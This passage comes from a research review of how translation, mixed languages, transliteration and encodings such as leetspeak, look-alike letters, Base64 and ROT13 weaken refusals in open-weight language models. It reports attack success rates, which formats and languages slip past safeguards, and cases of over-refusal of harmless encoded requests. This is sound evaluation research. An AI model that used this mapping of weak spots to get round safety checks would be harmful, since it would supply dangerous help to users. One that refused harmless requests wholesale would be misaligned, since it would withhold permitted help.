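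These figures are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly marked one safe answer in a thousand as unsafe, and its mistakes were independent, about 58% of requests would seem to have a successful variant even if none did. The figures for Olmo and Llama are too high for such errors to explain, and their single-attempt rates are also high. For Qwen and GPT-OSS, finding out how many of the rare successes are real would require checking them by hand.

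The subject of the request also matters. Averaged over the models, requests for misinformation and for help with cybercrime succeeded most often. Requests for harassment and bullying succeeded least often with every model. Among HarmBench's own categories, the highest success rate was 25.1%, for Apertus-8B on misinformation, followed by 24.9% for Apertus-70B on cybercrime.

### What local names add

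On average, the localised prompts didn't work better than the translated ones, even though they may name local extremist groups or slurs that a model's safety training never covered. Across languages, they lowered the attack success rate significantly for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. Apertus-8B was the exception on HarmBench, where its rate rose by about two points. The rate also rose for Olmo-3-7B, a smaller Olmo model, from 21.9% to 27.3%.

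Part of the overall drop in unsafe answers may arise because only some requests could take a local name. When the same requests were compared in the same 12 languages, the difference nearly disappeared. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 14.0% of prompts with general terms and 13.3% of those with local names in otherwise unchanged sentences. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% and 13.1%, respectively.

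Fewer than half of the requests that got an unsafe answer with at least one kind of prompt got one with both. Among the requests that got an unsafe answer with only one kind, roughly 45% got it with local names. *How I Aligned Your Model* treats this as evidence that localised prompts find failures that translation misses.

That may be right, but changing any detail can have a similar effect. On HarmBench, between 83% and 100% of each model's unsafe answers came from sentence templates that drew unsafe answers with some fillings but not others. Two sets of general terms might therefore also give quite different results, and comparing them would show how much of the difference is cultural.

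### Mixed languages and changed scripts

People often mix two languages in a sentence or type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, which a full translation doesn't capture. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested such changes in 18 languages on 385 harmful AdvBench requests, each paired with a harmless one. They used three small models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

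The table illustrates the four kinds of change with a harmless question in Russian and gives some of the results for Llama. Each percentage is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Change | Harmless example | Not refused by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Где находится вокзал? | about 8% on average in five common languages; Zulu 97%, Yoruba 100% |
| Mixed languages | Where is the вокзал? | Guaraní 46%, Yoruba 82%, Zulu 85% |
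| Changed script | Gde nakhoditsya vokzal? | Chinese 97%, Hindi 99%, Korean 99% |
| Repeated machine translation | The Russian sentence after a trip through English and back | Hindi 48%, against 15% for one translation |

Refusal rates could vary widely within one language, depending on the form of the text. Aya-Expanse failed to refuse 14% of Korean requests in ordinary script, 51% after repeated machine translation, and 98% in Latin letters.

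For these rates, however, Ifebi and colleagues count every non-refusal as a success, after discarding answers that were in the wrong language, had garbled characters or were shorter than 20 characters. A long answer that misunderstands the question still counts. Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks is ambiguous even for a human reader, so many of the 97% may be answers to questions the user never asked. Scoring how well the models answered the harmless twins could have settled this, but no one did.

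Qwen2.5's non-refusal rate fell from 75% to 0% in Yoruba and from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic after the prompts were converted to Latin letters. Both languages already use the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should change little apart from accents. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the script determines whether the conversion works, but for these two languages, a problem in how the team produced or scored the prompts seems at least as likely.

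*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reports a more careful experiment on mixed languages. It tests which part of a request matters by translating only one part into Chinese or Spanish, either the words that ask for something or the words that say what it is about. For a harmless request, the two Spanish versions might be "Escribe un poema about rain" and "Write a poem about lluvia".

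The researchers compared such pairs on 190 harmful requests with four models. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points less often when only the harmful content was in Spanish than when only the asking words were (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). A second judge put this difference at 12.1 points. The model also gave unsafe help 11.1 points more often when the harmful content was in Spanish, even though Spanish is one of the best-represented languages online.

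In Chinese, the difference for Mistral was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's chat model and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of about 5 points in some cases, but none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in every arrangement. The researchers added the Mistral tests after seeing the first results. They reached all four models through online services, so a provider's own filters may have affected the refusals.

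The experiment cannot show whether the meaning of the translated part matters or just its length. The phrases naming the harmful content averaged about 14 characters in Chinese, compared with 6 for the words making the request, so translating them put more foreign text into the prompt.

### Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and Swiss German

Nigerian Pidgin is a natural test of mixed language because it shares much of its vocabulary with English and its speakers often switch between the two. Anyanwu and colleagues tested six models, four of them with open weights. They wrote 228 of their 400 requests for Nigerian circumstances and adapted the rest from existing test sets. Native speakers scored a sample of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language, rating harm and understanding separately.

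| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba | Understood: Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |

Qwen3-32B provides the clearest evidence that translation can increase compliance. It understood most of the Pidgin requests and gave harmful answers about twice as often as in English. Its rate of harmful answers in Yoruba was 1%, but this is almost no evidence of safety, because the model understood only 8% of the requests.

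Llama-3.3-70B refused none of the requests in Yoruba. It understood 31% of them, less than half the share it understood in English, yet its rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, also to 31%. If those were largely the same answers, the model complied with almost everything it understood, but the published totals don't show how far the two groups overlap.

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies more often (11%) than replies that showed understanding of the request (8%). This is possible because a reply can contain hateful language without addressing the request. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Llama sometimes just repeated the Yoruba prompt, which may contain a slur.

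How alarming the rates are also depends on the kind of harm. Across all six models, requests for cultural stereotypes succeeded most often in Pidgin, at 44%, but the scoring rules for that category count overly positive generalisations about an ethnic group as well as negative ones. Requests for instructions for something dangerous or illegal succeeded 27% of the time in Pidgin, the same as in English.

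Swiss German is the one variety in MSafeTemp that many people would call a dialect. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 9.9% of the HarmBench requests in Swiss German, compared with 3.9% in standard German. On the WildGuardMix requests, the rates were almost the same, at 8.7% and 8.0%. Llama-3.3-70B gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in Swiss German on both sets of requests. These results give little reason to think that using a dialect reliably gets past a model's refusals.

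### Why the older studies look worse

Much of the published evidence comes from models with seven to nine billion parameters, released in 2024. Researchers like them because they are well known and run on a single graphics card. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested two Llama-3.1 models, two Qwen2.5 models and two closed models on HarmBench and AdvBench in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled the answers safe, unsafe or invalid, and only unsafe answers counted as successful attacks.

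They also tried two known jailbreaks, one that rewrites a request as a logical formula and one that surrounds it with a long adversarial prompt. The table compares plain HarmBench requests with requests surrounded by the adversarial prompt.

| Model and request | English | Arabic | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain | 2.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, adversarial prompt | 99.5% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 88.0% | 71.0% |
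| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 6.0% | 19.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adversarial prompt | 94.5% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain | 13.5% | 13.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adversarial prompt | 47.5% | 79.5% | 92.0% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

With plain requests, the models were much less safe in the rarer languages. With the adversarial prompt, the order reversed for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were more vulnerable in English than in any of the other four languages. A likely reason is that these models follow a long, complicated prompt better in languages they know well. Translating a jailbreak that already works on these two models would therefore make it less effective. On the larger Llama, however, the adversarial prompt worked far better in Turkish than in English.

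Atil and colleagues also tested two defences: an instruction that makes the model check its own answer, and a small classifier that screens answers afterwards. Both could help, but how much they helped depended on the model and the language.

The figures for plain requests are high partly because the models are old, but the figures also depend heavily on the scoring method. Llama-3.1-8B appears in so many studies that it can serve as a common reference.

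| Source | Language | What counted as success | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | Yoruba | any answer that was not a refusal | 100% |
| Atil and colleagues | Bengali | unsafe according to GPT-4o | 54% |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | average of 60 languages | unsafe according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 15.9% |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Yoruba | harmful according to native speakers | 11% |

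The two Yoruba figures are the most useful to compare. Although the requests differed, a model that understood 8% of the Yoruba requests in one study is very unlikely to have given real help with all of those in the other. The 54% for Bengali is harder to compare with the 15.9%. Both figures are based on HarmBench requests, but the 15.9% is an average over 60 languages, many of them common, and the two studies used different judges and translations.

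Newer models gave fewer unsafe answers than older ones on the same test. On a matched sample of 200 translated requests, *How I Aligned Your Model* found unsafe answers to 2.0% from Qwen3.5-9B and 11.0% from the older Llama-3.1-8B, although the two are about the same size. For Apertus, a Swiss model that two of the paper's three researchers helped build, the rate of unsafe answers on the full HarmBench set fell from 10.1% in the first 8B version to 1.9% in version 1.5. Its over-refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, so part of the improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

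Size gives much less protection. Apertus-70B did slightly worse in translation than the 8B model from the same release. Newer models aren't always safer either. Olmo-3-7B, from late 2025, gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of the translated HarmBench requests, more than the older Llama-3.1-8B. The developers' choices in safety training are the most likely explanation for such differences, but comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of those choices.

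### Which recent releases still fail

Of the newest models in the MSafeTemp comparison, Olmo-3.1-32B had high compliance rates in the most languages. It complied with 2.4% of requests in French and 3.0% in Chinese, but 24.4% in Greek and 25.8% in Albanian. Some rarer languages, such as Yoruba (16.8%) and Amharic (7.8%), had lower rates than Greek and Albanian, perhaps because the model understood fewer of the requests.

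Apertus-v1.5-8B has a low average rate of unsafe answers, but its rates are much higher in African languages. It gave unsafe answers to 8.4% of translated requests in Swahili, 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. With localised prompts, the rate reached 21.2% in Yoruba and 38.6% in Hausa, though the localised set has far fewer prompts in each language. Placing localised requests inside known jailbreak prompts raised the model's average rate across languages from 1.8% to 24.6%.

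The same jailbreak prompts got unsafe answers 16.6% of the time from Olmo-3.1-32B and 10.3% from Llama-3.3-70B, but only 2.0% from Gemma-4-31B, 0.2% from GPT-OSS-20B and less than 0.1% from Qwen3.5-27B. However, GPT-OSS also refused 56.0% of harmless requests disguised in the same way, and Qwen refused 31.1%. Gemma refused 13.2%, which arguably makes it the best balanced of the group on this test, despite its higher rate of unsafe answers to plain requests. On plain requests, it gave unsafe answers most often in Basque, at 10.3%, compared with 6.0% in English.

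Qwen3.5-27B has the strongest overall results, complying with at most 1.2% of translated HarmBench requests in any language. In the rarest languages, though, its low rates may reflect poor understanding. Its predecessor, Qwen3-32B, understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests that native speakers checked. MSafeTemp records whether a model refuses the harmless counterpart of a request, but not whether it answers it well. Until someone scores those answers, Qwen3.5's 0.7% compliance rate in Yoruba is not proof that it recognises harmful requests in that language.

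## Do encodings get past the refusals of open-weight models?

Full encodings such as Base64 rarely get harmful help from small open-weight models, mainly because the models can't read them. When the altered text is still readable, some models keep refusing harmful requests, some refuse nearly everything, and in one test a model stopped refusing more than half of the harmful requests. Larger models can read more encodings, but there is much less evidence about whether they still refuse.

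### From decorated text to full encodings

The table shows one harmless question in several altered forms, from the easiest to read to the hardest.

| Change | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis or invisible characters added | 🌍 What is the capital of Somalia? 🌍 | Ignore the extra characters |
| Look-alike letters | Whаt is thе cаpitаl оf Sоmаliа? | Treat some Cyrillic letters as Latin ones |
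| Leetspeak | Wh47 15 7h3 c4p174l 0f S0m4l14? | Read digits as letters |
| Base64 | V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBTb21hbGlhPw== | Decode the whole string |
| ROT13, a letter-shift cipher | Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Fbznyvn? | Shift every letter by 13 places |

A person sees nothing odd in the look-alike version. A model receives different characters, which its tokenizer usually splits into more tokens.

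### Seven versions of the same request

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, October 2026) compared such changes on five open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests, and a script turned each into six altered versions. The models gave 10,500 answers in all. An AI judge, helped by a simple rule for short refusals, sorted the answers into four outcomes: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure, and indeterminate (empty or garbled text).

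The table leaves out the few indeterminate answers. Its last column gives harmful compliance for the four models other than Mistral 7B.

| Version | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Harmful compliance without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Emojis | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
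| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 0.9% |
| Leetspeak with other changes | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% | 0.2% |

Mistral 7B accounts for most of the 22.87% compliance in plain text. It complied with 91% of the plain requests, so there were few refusals for an encoding to get past. For the other four models, look-alike letters left compliance about the same, and every other change brought it below 1%.

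With Base64, only two answers out of 1,500 (0.13%) gave harmful help, both from Gemma 2 9B. Almost two thirds of the answers were comprehension failures. Answers often included a claim to have decoded the text but responded to a different request. Mistral replied to an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and to one about breaking into Wi-Fi with instructions for folding paper aeroplanes. Leetspeak also caused misreadings. For example, Mistral interpreted "573p-by-573p" ("step-by-step") as an image size of 573 by 573 pixels.

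Maddula also followed the 343 cases in which a model had given harmful help in plain text. In Base64, none of them led to harmful help, but 299 led to comprehension failures and only 34 to safe responses. A test that counted only harmful answers would have shown a large gain in safety.

Some of the safe responses to Base64 are doubtful too. Nearly all of them came from Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama responded safely to more than 70% of the Base64 prompts, yet two other studies, discussed below, found that it can't decode Base64. It was probably refusing text it hadn't understood. Maddula's rules count any short refusal as safe, and Maddula acknowledges that such a refusal doesn't show how much the model understood.

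The comprehension-failure labels also seem less reliable than the automatic labels overall. A human annotator agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of 100 randomly sampled answers, but confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension-failure labels on answers to leetspeak, Base64 and mixed prompts. Of the other ten answers, six looked like safe responses and two like harmful compliance. All the models whose format Maddula recorded ran in compressed form, which may have made them worse at reading altered text. The study had no harmless prompts to measure that effect.

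The two Gemma models complied less often when prompts contained emojis or invisible characters, but probably because those prompts also reworded the request as a how-to question. Gemma 2's compliance fell from 12% in plain text to under 1% with either kind of character, even though it understood every prompt. The look-alike prompts were not reworded this way, and both models complied with them about as often as with plain text.

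### A much higher figure from a lenient judge

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Niloy and Rahaman gave seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters 50 requests each, disguised in a mixture of leetspeak, Base64, ROT13, pig Latin, spaced-out letters and multilingual text. By their main measure, 62.3% of the answers were harmful, more than for role-play or any other attack they tried. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 60%, whereas Maddula found a harmful compliance rate of at most 2.3% for the same model with any kind of altered text.

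The prompts differed, but the scoring probably explains much of the gap. The 62.3% includes answers that the judge rated only partly harmful, and the judge rated only 7.1% as fully harmful. The judge was Phi-4-14B, one of the models under test, and it saw only the first 500 characters of each answer. A non-expert who checked some labels by hand found much lower rates of harm, and Niloy and Rahaman call their headline figure provisional.

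Their second judge shows how easily such tests go wrong. It looked for stock refusal phrases but recognised only straight apostrophes, so at least 80 of the 472 "successful attacks" it counted were refusals in which the model had written "can't" or a similar word with a curly apostrophe.

### What harmless prompts reveal

A model that refuses an encoded harmful request may have recognised the harm, or it may refuse anything in that encoding. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguished these cases by encoding harmless requests as well. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, such as defamation.

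The main comparison uses look-alike letters. All four models could read them, correctly restating the altered text 88% to 98% of the time when asked. The last two columns of the table give the harm gap, which is the difference between the two refusal rates in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Look-alike: harmful refused | Look-alike: harmless refused | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, look-alike |
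|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 82 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 81 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 79 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 37 | 28 |

All four models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in look-alike letters, so they would look about equally safe in a test without harmless prompts. But Llama also refused 99% of the harmless requests, and its harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 82 points to zero. Qwen still distinguished between the two kinds of request fairly well, with a gap of 61 points.

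The judge also counted answers as refusals if they only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other annotators labelled a sample of the judge's refusals, and one put 63% of them in this group and the other 49%. Llama's refusal of everything may therefore be partly a failure to answer. Repetition doesn't explain the lost harm gap, though, because leaving out the answers that only repeated the request hardly changed the gap.

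Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, when they tried a single harmless prompt with each of their attacks and saw a model refuse it. This control takes little work, but few later studies used it. Zhang and colleagues checked 11 papers on attacks that transform the text, and only one had measured refusals of harmless text transformed in the same way.

### The wrapper can matter more than the encoding

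Encoded test prompts usually come with a wrapper, a sentence that tells the model the text is encoded. The wrapper alone might affect refusals, so Zhang and colleagues also put it around ordinary, unencoded text. They reran the other conditions at the same time, which is why some figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harm gap, plain text | Harm gap, wrapper around plain text | Harm gap, wrapper and look-alike letters |
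|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

The wrapper, a sentence claiming that the text is encoded, caused most of the reduction in the harm gap for Llama and Tülu. With the wrapper alone and every letter normal, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. The wrapper made almost no difference to Qwen, whose harm gap shrank only when the letters changed. Mistral distinguished harmful from harmless requests somewhat better with the wrapper than without it, but the look-alike letters removed that improvement.

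A result for "encoded prompts" may therefore depend largely on how the researchers introduced the encoding. It may also be weak evidence of how models respond when people paste in text with a few stray Cyrillic letters and don't mention them. Maddula's look-alike prompts had no such introduction, but they also had no harmless versions for comparison, so we can't tell whether Llama's refusals were any more selective there.

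### A second encoding with a different result

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings. They kept only those that a model could read and that didn't distort the results by producing too many repeated prompts. Only the look-alike letters and a bold alphabet that Unicode provides for mathematics met both conditions for more than one model. Llama, Qwen and Tülu read the bold letters perfectly, while Mistral couldn't read them at all and refused everything.

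When requests were written in bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones, a gap of 18 points instead of zero. Qwen's gap was 77 points, almost as large as in plain text. Whether Llama loses the entire gap between harmful and harmless requests therefore depends on the particular encoding.

The bold letters also produced the best evidence from these small models that an encoding can get past refusals. Tülu refused 95% of the harmful requests in plain text but only 44% in bold letters, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Since the judge counted repetitions and irrelevant answers as refusals, most of the other 56% of responses must have engaged with the request in some way. How much harmful help they contained is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues chose not to report attack success. The judge they had tried for that measure wrongly flagged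 61% to 70% of answers to harmless requests in plain text.

### Refusals through a full training pipeline

Comparing finished models can't show which part of their training caused the differences between them. Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model after each of its three training stages, all built from the same base weights, so Zhang and colleagues could test each version. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The third uses reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

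| After this stage | Harm gap, plain text | Harm gap, look-alike | Difference | Harmful look-alike requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 55 | 20 | 35 | 99% |
| Learning from preferences | 79 | 29 | 50 | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 | 46 | 34 | 94% |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap in look-alike text rose by 26 points (95% interval 14 to 38). This happened entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests, 48% instead of 79%. Its refusal rate for harmful encoded requests, the usual measure, fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be chance. A benchmark that used only harmful prompts would therefore have shown no change or a slight decline, even though the model got much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

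The harm gap in plain text rose by about as much, so look-alike text ended as far behind as it started. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the later training never narrows this difference, but in their figures it grew to 50 points in the second stage and shrank to 34 in the third, when the harm gap rose by 17 points for look-alike text and barely moved for plain text. Reinforcement learning may have helped specifically with the altered text, but one training pipeline and 100 requests of each kind are too little evidence to be sure.

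### Which encodings can open-weight models read?

Several widely studied open-weight models can't decode Base64 or ROT13. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the four models they tested could read Base64. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried both encodings on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. None could decode ROT13, and only the two Qwen models could decode Base64. Qwen2.5-7B was among the models that failed in Zhang's study, so the ability to read Base64 seems to appear somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters in this family, though the two tests were not identical.

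A large model can still fail to decode ROT13. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) used nine ciphers to encrypt 262 invented pieces of private information, such as a passport number. They showed each model three examples of a cipher and asked it to decode a new text. An answer counted only if every character was right. The table gives the results for open-weight models, with a closed model for comparison.

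| Model | ROT13 texts decoded exactly | Average over nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 83.2% | 45.1% |

Models with around 70 billion parameters decoded almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did far better, although QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got only 1.5% of the ROT13 texts right. The exact-match rule understates what all the models could do in practice, because one wrong letter counts as a failure even if the model got enough letters right to interpret the text.

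*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concludes from tests on closed models that models decode only encodings that appear in their pretraining text. *CipherBank* gives a reason to doubt this for reasoning models. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1 decoded 24% of the texts in one cipher that Li and colleagues had devised themselves and 13% in another. The first cipher resembles a puzzle that OpenAI had published, so the model may have seen something similar in training. Still, it seems possible for a model to work out an unfamiliar encoding from a few examples.

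Reading an encoding is also a different skill from writing it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tried to get four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT13, but none produced legible text, even for a question about the capital of Hawaii. Someone who only wants to disguise a request doesn't need the model to write in the encoding, so the models' failure to write ROT13 offers little protection.

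### Does inability to read an encoding protect a model for long?

Once a successor can read the encoding, one remaining obstacle for an attacker is the loss of competence that jailbreaks often cause. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax", and usually express it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly and only 60% under a jailbreak has lost a quarter of its accuracy.

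Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss in Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless biology questions with known answers. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Decoding skill was a main reason for the difference. In an audit of three models' answers, each model generally answered accurately under the jailbreaks it decoded well (a correlation of 0.79), and the strongest of the three could read ciphers that Haiku could not.

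Some loss remained, and it was larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall. In a preliminary trial of a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less useful.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, an earlier study of open-weight models, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found no such trend. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. Because the correct answers were known, they could measure how much each jailbreak reduced accuracy. Some barely reduced it, but under one that repeatedly reworded the question, the 70-billion-parameter model lost up to 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics. The losses were about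 as large for the 405-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion one.

The difference in attacks probably explains part of this disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers. A cipher preserves every word of the question, so a more capable model can recover all of it, but a rewording may lose or change information that no model can restore. Their range of models was also narrower in one respect, because the three Llamas belong to a single generation and differ mainly in size. Still, their results show that a larger model doesn't always lose less.

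Translation was one of the eight methods. On the hardest mathematics questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 40% of its accuracy when the prompts were translated. An attacker who translates a request may therefore get a noticeably worse answer than they would in English, even from a fairly large model.

### What this means for larger open-weight models

Given the Claude results, larger open-weight models will likely also read more encodings and answer better through them, and DeepSeek-R1's decoding scores support this. But the Claude study measured how well models answered harmless questions, not how often they refused harmful ones. Most of its jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. A downloaded model may have no filter, and adding a standard guard model might not help, since two guard models tested in *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) blocked none of 100 harmful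 prompts in Base64. Whether such a model answers a harmful request it can read then depends on its trained refusals.

In the few direct tests, open-weight models sometimes still refused encoded requests. Orgad and colleagues gave Base64 versions of harmful requests to the two Qwen models that could read them, and used a StrongREJECT classifier to score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the requests in ordinary English. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.11, compared with 0.10, a difference well within the variation between runs. About a fifth of each model's answers to Base64 requests scored above 0.3, so some requests got through, but neither model became broadly compliant.

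Maddula's leetspeak results for GPT-OSS-20B are similar. The study reports this model separately because some of its answers, including all 300 to Base64 prompts, came back empty after a change in settings, though none of the leetspeak answers did. The model responded safely to 94% of the leetspeak prompts, misunderstood 4% and complied with under 2%, so it apparently had little trouble reading leetspeak or refusing harmful requests written in it.

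Some of that safety may again come from models refusing harmless encoded requests too. Zhang and colleagues credit only one earlier attack paper with measuring such refusals. In that paper, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly treated up to 40% of harmless encoded requests as unsafe. The researchers had deliberately kept some alarming words in those requests, which would make such mistakes more likely.

A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did worse. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports that the model correctly decoded 85 of 100 prompts in a letter-shift cipher and produced hazardous code in response to 38. One set of 100 prompts is too small to establish a general rate, but it shows that a large open-weight model can read a disguised request and still fail to refuse it.

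## Why do refusals weaken when the model still understands?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili but refuses it in English may have failed to recognise the harm in Swahili, or recognised it and answered anyway. The answer can be the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell which happened by counting refusals. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine the values it computes as it reads the request. These measurements suggest that in many languages the model detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal, and that in the rarest languages it may hardly detect the harm at all.

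### Harmfulness as a direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. To represent a whole request, researchers usually take the activation at the end of the prompt, when the model has read all of it. The numbers act as coordinates, so each request is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

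If harmful and harmless requests tend to lie in different parts of that space, the line from the average harmless point to the average harmful point gives the harmfulness direction:

v = (H − N) ÷ |H − N|

Here H is the average activation for a set of harmful requests, N is the average for a set of harmless ones, and |H − N| is the distance between the two. Dividing by the distance gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of any new request is the projection of its activation, h, onto that direction:

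s = h · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If activations had only two numbers, with N at (1, 1) and H at (4, 5), the difference would be (3, 4), its length would be 5, and v would be (0.6, 0.8). A request at (5, 5) would then score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, while one at (1, 2) would score 2.2.

This method picks up any average difference between the two sets of requests. That difference may be harm, but it may also be subject matter, length or style, so the result depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers choose.

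### Parallel directions, overlapping groups

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these directions across 14 languages. The researchers built a dataset for this, PolyRefuse, which combines harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar sets with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate to translate the requests into the 13 languages other than English. The table shows the share of 572 harmful requests that three models did not refuse in four of the languages.

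| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues report these figures as compliance rates, but their judge model labeled every answer as either refusal or compliance, so confused answers count as compliance. Many of the Yoruba answers were probably confused, since Llama-3.1-8B understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests in Anyanwu and colleagues' study.

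The models' refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Suppressing a direction found in one language (English, German, Chinese or Thai) weakened refusals in the others. The models therefore seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse across languages, although nobody trained them to do so.

If the signal is shared, something else must explain why refusals fail more often in some languages. Wang and colleagues point to how poorly the models separate harmful from harmless requests in those languages. In English, the two kinds of request form distinct groups of points, but in other languages the groups lie closer together or overlap. Harmful requests that got past the models' refusals fell between the two groups.

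The silhouette score measures the separation by comparing each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more distinct groups. Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai.

These scores don't predict refusals well, though. Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, which is better than in German, yet it failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Qwen's scores show the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if the group is poorly separated from the harmless one. Llama also refuses reliably in German, even though its harmful and harmless groups are much less distinct there than in English, so indistinct groups can't be the whole explanation.

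### Scores that are too low to trigger a refusal

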